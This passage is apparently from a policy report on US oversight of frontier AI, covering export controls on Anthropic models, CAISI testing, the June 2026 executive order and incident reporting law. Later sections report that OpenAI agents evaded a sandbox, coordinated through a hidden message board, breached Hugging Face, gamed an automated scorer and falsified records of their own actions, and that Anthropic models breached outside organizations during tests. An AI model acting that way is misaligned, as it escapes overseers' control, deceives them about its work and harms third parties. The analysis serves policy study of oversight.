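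The letter has a much stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access is probably a release of technology, as the Harvard essay concedes. But Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The June 26 letter restored foreign employees' access to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5, the version with the reported fault.

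### From military intelligence to a worldwide ban

Even if using a model counts as an export, § 744.22 concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, so it does not obviously justify requiring a license for a civilian in Portugal.

The argument for the wider ban rests on the risk of diversion, meaning that an item will reach someone other than its declared user. Intelligence officers do not sign up under their own names. They can work through companies in friendly countries and hide their location by routing traffic through another country with a virtual private network (VPN). If a developer cannot tell Russian intelligence officers from other foreign users, a license requirement limited to Russia would stop very little. Mayer Brown accepted that the reported abilities of these models gave the government a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence.

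But nearly every online service has that weakness. If it were enough, BIS could extend any country-specific rule to the whole world, and the regulation's list of countries would no longer limit anything. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or use. The same reasoning would also apply to Americans, whom the letter did not cover, because an American can pass a model's answers to a foreign officer as easily as a Canadian can.

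The government could use the ECRA provision, which has no country list, to justify the order's worldwide reach. It would then need to show that it had properly identified the models as an emerging technology. It cannot easily answer both objections with the same provision.

Sanctions law would not clearly have worked better. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). But as the Harvard essay notes, IEEPA bars the president from restricting "informational materials," a category that might include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

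Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" while the order's legal basis was still secret. The Harvard essay, written once the text was available, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain," which is the better-supported assessment. The order could probably have survived a legal challenge as a control on foreign access to the weights, but would have been vulnerable as a ban on ordinary use by foreigners everywhere.

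### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company, makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company said the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader reason in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, asking what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

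Legion argued that the order went beyond what either ECRA or IEEPA allows, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement in the meantime. The claim that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority was well chosen, because ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not prevent a court from considering it.

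*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, July 7, 2026) reported that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls. The court therefore never decided the claims. The case set no precedent, and BIS can still claim the power it used.

A future challenge may be just as hard to finish. The developer has the most at stake but needs the government's goodwill to get its model back. Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" on the day Legion filed. A customer loses its reason to sue once the developer and the government settle.

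### Kessler and his critics in Congress

In July, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about Jassy's reported warning. Kessler would not confirm or deny that the warning had taken place, but he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of the model's "dissemination." Jayapal saw the order as an example of ad hoc enforcement.

Representative Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in President Trump's June 2 executive order.

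This comes close to what R Street had objected to a month earlier, when it argued that the letter amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the June 2 order had ruled out, with even less process. The objection is too strong legally. The clause ruling out preclearance limits only the June 2 order, not the powers Commerce already had by statute, and Lutnick acted after the release rather than before it. The objection is more convincing about incentives, because a developer that has seen a product disappear three days after launch has good reason to ask permission next time.

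The members who wrote to Lutnick wanted published criteria. They asked what standard he had applied, whether freely downloadable models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the requirement. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

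### What the order reached

The episode showed that the executive branch can take a frontier model off the market very quickly when the model runs only on the company's own servers. Anthropic cut off access the same night, which nobody could have done if the company had published the weights. R Street argued that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that an inspector can visit. It had a point about sorting users by nationality, but a company can shut off a model it hosts itself.

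Most of the result was a side effect, though, because the letter controlled who could receive the models and set no standard for how safe they had to be. Reddie described a mismatch between possessing a technology, which export law was built to control, and having access to a capability. The danger officials cited was a tool for breaking into American computers. The attacker's citizenship makes little difference to that danger, because a criminal in Ohio could have used the same bypass as an intelligence officer in Moscow.

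The government eventually got a better safeguard for American users, because the new classifier works the same way for everyone. It bargained for this, using the license requirement as leverage. The two provisions set no standard for how strong a classifier must be, and they did not authorize Lutnick to require one for models that only Americans use.

He would have had even less leverage over a model that had escaped its developer's control, because Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept running and training both models throughout the 18 days.

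A similar order from BIS may cut off fewer users next time. American users lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners, and a developer that fears another letter has a reason to start checking citizenship. If Anthropic had been doing this on June 12, it could have obeyed the letter and still offered Fable 5, with the bypass still working, to all US citizens and permanent residents.

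## Voluntary testing: CAISI and the June 2026 executive order

Unlike export controls, which depend on who receives a model, safety tests examine what the model can do. Fixing a weakness found in testing therefore helps prevent misuse by users of any nationality. The federal government has tested frontier models since 2024 through CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury and the security agencies to design a second review, but developers can legally decline to take part in either one.

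### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 under President Biden's order on AI. The department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory whose standards companies mostly adopt by choice. Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and presented the change as a move away from regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

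As of June 2026, CAISI has no statute of its own, although bills in Congress would give it one. It works under NIST's general powers to do research, cooperate with companies and develop voluntary standards, which Congress extended to AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Under these powers, CAISI can test a model that a company offers, but it can't require any company to offer one. The lack of a statute also leaves CAISI exposed to politics, since a commerce secretary can rename it or change its priorities without asking Congress.

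### What developers hand over

In the first two agreements, made in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

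Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. At the end of June, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models, according to the New York Times report in Deccan Herald. Tom's Hardware had overlooked Meta when it concluded, after the May signings, that every major American developer took part.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These versions are useful because when a model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, the tester learns that the refusal worked but not whether the model could have answered. A user who later gets past the safeguards, or a thief who removes them, will have access to all of the model's capabilities. NIST has described CAISI's access only in general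 terms, so it is unclear whether developers ever hand over the weights or only let evaluators use the model on company servers.

The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can ask questions whose answers are secret. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

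CAISI has published only some of its results. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no agreement with DeepSeek because the company had already published the models' weights. The evaluators compared the three models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 sets of test tasks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

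The same evaluation also measured how easily an attacker could misuse the models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluators also ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and planted hostile instructions in the material they handled. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American frontier models to obey them, for example by sending out a user's login details.

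These results are useful to anyone choosing a model to install. They are much less useful for judging catastrophic risk, because the most capable models tested were American and the evaluators included them mainly for comparison. The choice to study Chinese models was also partly political, since the administration had told CAISI to do so in its AI Action Plan.

An earlier report, published by the American and British institutes in December 2024, came closer to the purpose of the agreements. It covered their tests of OpenAI's o1 before its release. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model they tested, but the institutes had no rule for what score would make a model too dangerous to release.

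### When a test goes badly

The agreements set no public pass mark. If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer and other agencies, and the developer can fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the results it hopes for. CAISI has no power to subpoena documents, get a court order or force a company to disclose what it knows, as The Next Web reported in its coverage of the May agreements. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model could legally decline to submit the model.

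The center can also pass a warning to an agency with stronger powers, such as BIS, which relies on the center to assess models. A bad test result could therefore lead to an export order that restricts foreign users.

Amazon's researchers, not government testers, found the bypass that led to the June 2026 export order, although Anthropic says the government had helped test the safeguards. Testers can try only a small share of the ways people will attack a model, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. A pre-release review therefore works best if testing continues after release, as CAISI's agreements allow.

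### The review in the June 2 order

Executive Order 14409 had a false start. The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final White House text gave the agencies 60 days to design a review with the following steps:

1. The agencies build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model," after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and the head of CISA.
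2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development passes that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often described them instead as a period before public release (e.g., Breaking Defense, 2026). Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply with the order.

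No step lets an official reject a model. The review is meant to give defenders a head start. A model that can find thousands of software flaws is less dangerous if hospitals and banks have used it to repair their systems before criminals get it. Anthropic had already done something similar on its own with Project Glasswing. The approach suits cyberattacks because software owners can patch a flaw in days. It would help much less against a model that could design a pathogen, since nobody can prepare a population for an unknown disease in a month.

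The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, so it has some of the best hackers in the government. It also has a conflict of interest, because it may prefer to keep a newly found software flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers, even though hospitals and others running the same software need a patch.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in designing the review, through NIST's director, although CAISI, the department's own center, had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

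Most of the order's other tasks concern defense against hackers. The Treasury Department had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real and distribute patches. Without coordination, several companies might scan the same software, flood its owner with duplicate reports and leave other programs unexamined.

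CISA had the same 30 days to issue its binding directives to civilian agencies and to expand programs that use AI for defense. It must also help state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This part of the order lets CISA direct federal agencies but only offer help to hospitals and banks.

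### A framework nobody outside has seen

The agencies apparently met their main deadline of August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It is also unclear how far the Treasury and CISA have carried out their own tasks.

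People familiar with the plans told Politico that the review would cover only American developers' top models and exempt cheaper AI software. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which relayed that report, defended the secrecy of the tests. Its columnist granted that nobody would accept secret tests for cars or medicines, but argued that AI safety science was too young for there to be much to hide. He thought the review was valuable mainly because it would show the government early what was coming, including for offensive cyber operations, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

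That argument justifies keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on purpose, but it doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result without helping attackers. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that skipped the review had a model that belonged in it. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to accept AI outputs on "institutional faith."

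### Whether a president could order more

Collin Hogue-Spears, a manager at a security company, called voluntary review the "legal ceiling" without action by Congress. That is his own reading of the law, and no court has ruled on the question. He told SecureWorld that China had required filings for generative AI services since 2023 and that the European Union had imposed documentation duties on developers of general-purpose models in 2025. Both rest on binding rules that the United States lacks. The Trump administration sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, but it dealt with overriding state AI laws and has not become law.

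He is probably right about the broadest mandatory review, which would require every developer to submit a frontier model before releasing it to Americans. No statute clearly gives an agency that power. Under *Youngstown*, the president cannot grant it himself, and since *Loper Bright*, an agency cannot count on a judge to accept a creative reading of an old law.

Narrower requirements are more plausible. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make some developers report the results of their own safety tests, which compelled disclosure but not testing by the government. BIS could require testing as a condition of an export license, if a court accepted that foreigners' use of a model is an export. The president can also set terms for federal purchases, and could tell agencies to buy only models that had gone through the review. None of these measures would bind a developer that had no foreign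 users, sold nothing to the government and did not publish its results, but few frontier developers could operate that way.

The term "legal ceiling" therefore fairly describes the limit on a general licensing system but overstates the limits on everything else. The June 2 order disclaims any authority for mandatory preclearance, but other laws may allow the government to penalize a company that declines voluntary testing.

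### The cost of staying out

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, referred to such a penalty in July when he said his bureau had tools to use against developers that did not follow the voluntary process. He also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, according to S&P Global (2026).

A developer that hosts its own models and has customers abroad can easily compare joining the review with refusing. Joining means giving up some confidentiality and waiting up to 30 days before its first partners get the model. Refusing could bring a letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days. The developer might win a lawsuit over the letter, but that would take months, and a rival could release a better model in the meantime.

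OpenAI's behavior in June fits this calculation. It restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request before the agencies had finished designing the framework, though it said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI may also have wanted to be cautious with a powerful model, so its compliance does not prove it acted out of fear.

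The government can also end up deciding who the trusted partners are. The order describes choosing them as a collaboration, but Lutnick himself had approved the list for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Semafor reported that officials had worried that some partners with earlier access were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Lawyers had noticed the pattern by the summer. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the lasting institutions it creates. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) found that oversight was growing through existing powers and informal coordination rather than new AI laws. Mayer Brown warned that if BIS can regulate remote use of a model, its authority could extend to a wide range of online services that export controls have never covered.

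Private pressure may also lead developers to submit models for review. An industry commentator in CPO Magazine noted that NIST's cybersecurity framework is also voluntary in many contexts, but companies come under pressure to follow it once auditors, insurers and customers expect it. An insurer might one day charge more to cover a model that skipped review, but it would need a way to find out, and the current AI testing framework is secret.

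BIS can put the least pressure on developers that publish their model's weights, because publication generally takes the weights outside the export regulations, and on developers that keep a model entirely for their American staff.

### Ten million dollars and an acting director

CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. BIS spends about twelve times CAISI's budget on enforcement alone. CAISI also has more to test than the British institute, because far more leading developers are based in the United States. Its small budget limits how many specialists it can hire away from laboratories that pay very high salaries, and how long they can spend on each model.

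The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign after only days in charge. Some officials attributed this to the White House's feud with the company. Chris Fall took over and announced the May agreements, but resigned within months. In November the head of NIST was also the center's acting director.

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the new order. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. The White House also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept evaluating models internally. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated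 Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

The White House has become more involved in the center's daily work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an October summary of a report by The Information, says that in about April Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage the center. It also says the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials from the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is.

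Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, wanted officials to explain their decisions in public. CAISI never had much legal independence, since it belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president. Its main protections were custom and the publication of its findings. A scientist can point to a public report if an official misstates the result, but CAISI has now lost most of that protection.

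However, there is a serious argument for bringing the center closer to the president. CAISI cannot stop a release, so its tests matter only if someone with power acts on them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. If they had been in regular contact with the White House, officials might have weighed their view before sending the June letter. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. The president's advisers could also ask Congress to give the center a larger budget, and agencies might respond to its requests faster.

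The results so far are discouraging. In the months after Lutnick's reported invitation, the center lost two directors and stopped publishing, and by November its budget had not grown. Six months is a short time to judge by, and feuds within the administration may explain some of the losses. But influence with the president is most useful to a testing center when it has bad news about a popular product, which is also when its officials are most likely to be punished for reporting it.

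### Cyberattacks and the risks the order omits

The NSA's threshold measures only cyber capabilities, so the June 2 order and CAISI's agreements cover different risks:

| Risk | June 2 order | CAISI's announced testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by a user | Decides which models the review covers | Included |
| Biological or chemical weapon | Not mentioned | Included |
| Theft of model weights | Mentioned only as theft of intellectual property | Not a stated focus |
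| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not a stated focus |

Testing can show how much damage a model could do if a foreign state stole its weights. The results might persuade the developer to spend more on security, but neither the order nor the agreements requires the developer to do so. Early access could add to the risk of theft if it put copies of the model in more places. The order tries to limit this risk by making access subject to rules on cybersecurity and insider threats.

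Voluntary testing is better suited to foreign users who reach a dangerous model over the internet and to Americans who use a model at home to prepare mass harm. Export law and diplomacy barely address the second case. CAISI can test whether a model would help with a biological weapon, whether the user is foreign or American. But if the results were alarming and the developer released the model anyway, no agency described so far could clearly stop Americans from using it. The June 2 review would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

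A model that escapes during its developer's own training or testing is the hardest case for both systems. The order lets a developer consult the government about a model under development, but the access period leads up to the release to partners, and the developer may have used the model internally for months by then. The order's clause on AI agents concerns people who use agents to break the law. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and its evaluators could look for signs that a model evades its operators, but they would need better methods. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the outcome, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake the agent made in the process.

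The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was a failure of this kind, because it came from steps that OpenAI's agent took during an internal test. The White House finished its framework about three weeks later. Even if the framework had been in force, it would not have required OpenAI to show the model to the government before the test.

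## What the government can learn and stop before a model is released

Loss of control can begin while a developer is still training a model or using it internally. Export law barely applies this early, and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer offers it. But from October 2023 to January 2025, the federal government required some developers to report what they were training.

### The 2023 reporting duty

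President Biden's order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. Officials can also inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

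BIS already surveyed defense-related industries under this section, and on January 26, 2024, it sent AI developers a mandatory survey. In September it proposed a rule to make the reports regular, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Each quarter, a company would have to notify BIS of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover at least:

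- how the company protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and any fixes that followed;
- anything else that bore on the model's safety or on national security.

BIS wanted to know whether tests had shown that a model could help someone acquire biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. Its definition of a covered model also mentioned evading human control through deception. The reporting duty therefore dealt directly with loss of control, unlike the June 2026 order.

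To see how soon a large training run would reach the threshold, suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose also that the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The proposal would also have required owners of large computing clusters with fast internal connections to report them, even if nobody trained a large model on them. This rule covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second. These 100,000 chips have exactly that maximum, so adding one more would have meant the owner had to report the cluster.

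The example also shows that quarterly reports could have come too late. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that decided on April 16 to start a run at once would have finished it in mid-May, notified BIS by July 15 and owed its first answers in mid-August. Few companies would start such a run without planning it well in advance, so most would have reported the plan earlier. But the schedule was much better suited to following the industry's plans than to catching an accident.

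BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, and that the new reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. This threshold only determined which companies had to answer questions, whereas the Gladstone plan used compute levels to determine which models a company could build. A company with a harmless model above the threshold would only have to do extra paperwork. A dangerous model that took little compute to train could still fall below the threshold, and BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data, with a threshold a thousand times lower.

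A compute threshold is especially useful at this stage because it applies whether or not the developer plans to release the model. The model behind most of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, so it would probably have exceeded the threshold.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS issued a final rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports but left the statute unchanged.

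### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Critics objected that Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about producing military supplies, to regulate commercial software. Section 705 allows the government to gather information needed to carry out the act, but the order did not require anyone to produce anything. If a possible military use were enough, the government could demand safety data from almost any industry, indefinitely. A company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, since Congress has never clearly said that the act covers AI safety.

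BIS pointed out that the statute expressly allows studies of whether American industry can "support the national defense." The statute defines national defense to include homeland security. Manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. BIS added that the government had to prepare defense companies for adversaries who might use the same models to develop weapons.

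This is a good answer for a model that the military or its suppliers might use, and for questions about how a developer protects its weights, but it is less convincing for a prototype that the developer will never sell. Even then, BIS could have argued that it needed to know what the prototype could do to American defenses. No court ruled on the question. A survey would have been easier to defend than a license requirement, because the act mentions collecting information but not approving models.

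### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

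The trouble had started two months earlier, during ordinary training. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Agents in training runs try to get around the internet block, leave notes for one another and eventually get online. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal software service during an evaluation. The on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
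| July 5 | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of the service, and take it offline. Cyber evaluations resume on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and stops the evaluation. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
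| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." That is true of the alert on July 19, but Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days earlier. In a later account, OpenAI was more open about what its staff had missed in May and June.

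Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after someone had notified the FBI (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). No federal statute specifically requires a developer to report that a model has escaped, so these contacts were probably voluntary.

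Congress also had to ask for a briefing. On July 31, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, requested one in a letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened.

The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the May incidents, and excluded its own response to the intrusion. It could also remove nonpublic information from the published account. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

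OpenAI had said that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Despite the limits on their investigation, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. The agents had also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small successful falsifications. An agency that demanded only a developer's logs might therefore get an inaccurate account, even from an honest company.

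### Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's September pause

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the first breach at least three months after it happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, a decision it made itself.

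OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the second pause to September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had announced that it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both may be right, since a company that has just reviewed earlier escapes is likely to react strongly to a new one.

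The September response was much faster than the one in June, when the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI told the public within five days and accepted a large setback to its own research. But OpenAI itself decided that it could restart once it was confident in the additional safeguards, and no federal agency had to agree that they were good enough.

### What could compel a report or a halt

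A president could revive the reporting duty with a new order under the Defense Production Act. One narrower use of section 705 would be to subpoena a developer after a model escapes and question its engineers under oath. Either use would face the old objection about the act's purpose. Section 705 is also temporary. Congress's 2018 extension ran to September 30, 2025, so a new demand would depend on a later renewal.

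Stopping a training run would be harder. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. The government could argue that this lets it take computing power away from a dangerous run. A judge would probably be skeptical, because Congress wrote the act to get things made, and it sets no safety standards for developers.

Emergency economic powers fit even less well. To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States. A foreign state stealing model weights would fit that description, but an American company's agent escaping from an American data center would not. Foreign shareholdings would not turn a domestic accident into a foreign threat, even though IEEPA covers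 property in which a foreigner has an interest and a developer may well have foreign investors. Harvard Law Review considered Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on foreign technology, as a basis for restricting access to models, but noted that it was designed to control imports.

IEEPA is more useful for learning what foreigners are training on American computers. In January 2024, BIS proposed using it to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal did not cover American developers.

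The Communications Act of 1934 also lets the president close communications facilities after he proclaims a war or the threat of one. He might be able to use this power to disconnect a data center, but a model's escape during testing would not normally come close to meeting that condition.

Cyber incident rules are a more natural source of information. Once CISA issues a final rule, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to the agency within 72 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The proposed rule would cover most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology.

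That would probably include OpenAI. The duty covers intrusions into a company's own systems, so the victim of an escaped agent would normally file the report. But OpenAI's agents had also taken control of parts of its own research network before they reached Hugging Face. CISA could argue that this was also a reportable incident, though OpenAI might answer that no outsider had broken in. On CISA's reading, the agency could have learned of the problem in early July, before the Hugging Face intrusion, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

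Developers that go public will also have to follow a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, which requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. SecureWorld reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. But investors and the public have different interests, so the rule might not cover a model's escape that alarms safety researchers but doesn't affect the company's profits.

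### California, New York and Illinois

The states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number that Biden's order used. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the main duties:

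- Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
- The same large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule they specify.

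The last duty addresses the stage that federal law mostly does not cover. But it depends on the developer's own assessment, and a company cannot summarize a danger it has not recognized. In June, for example, OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

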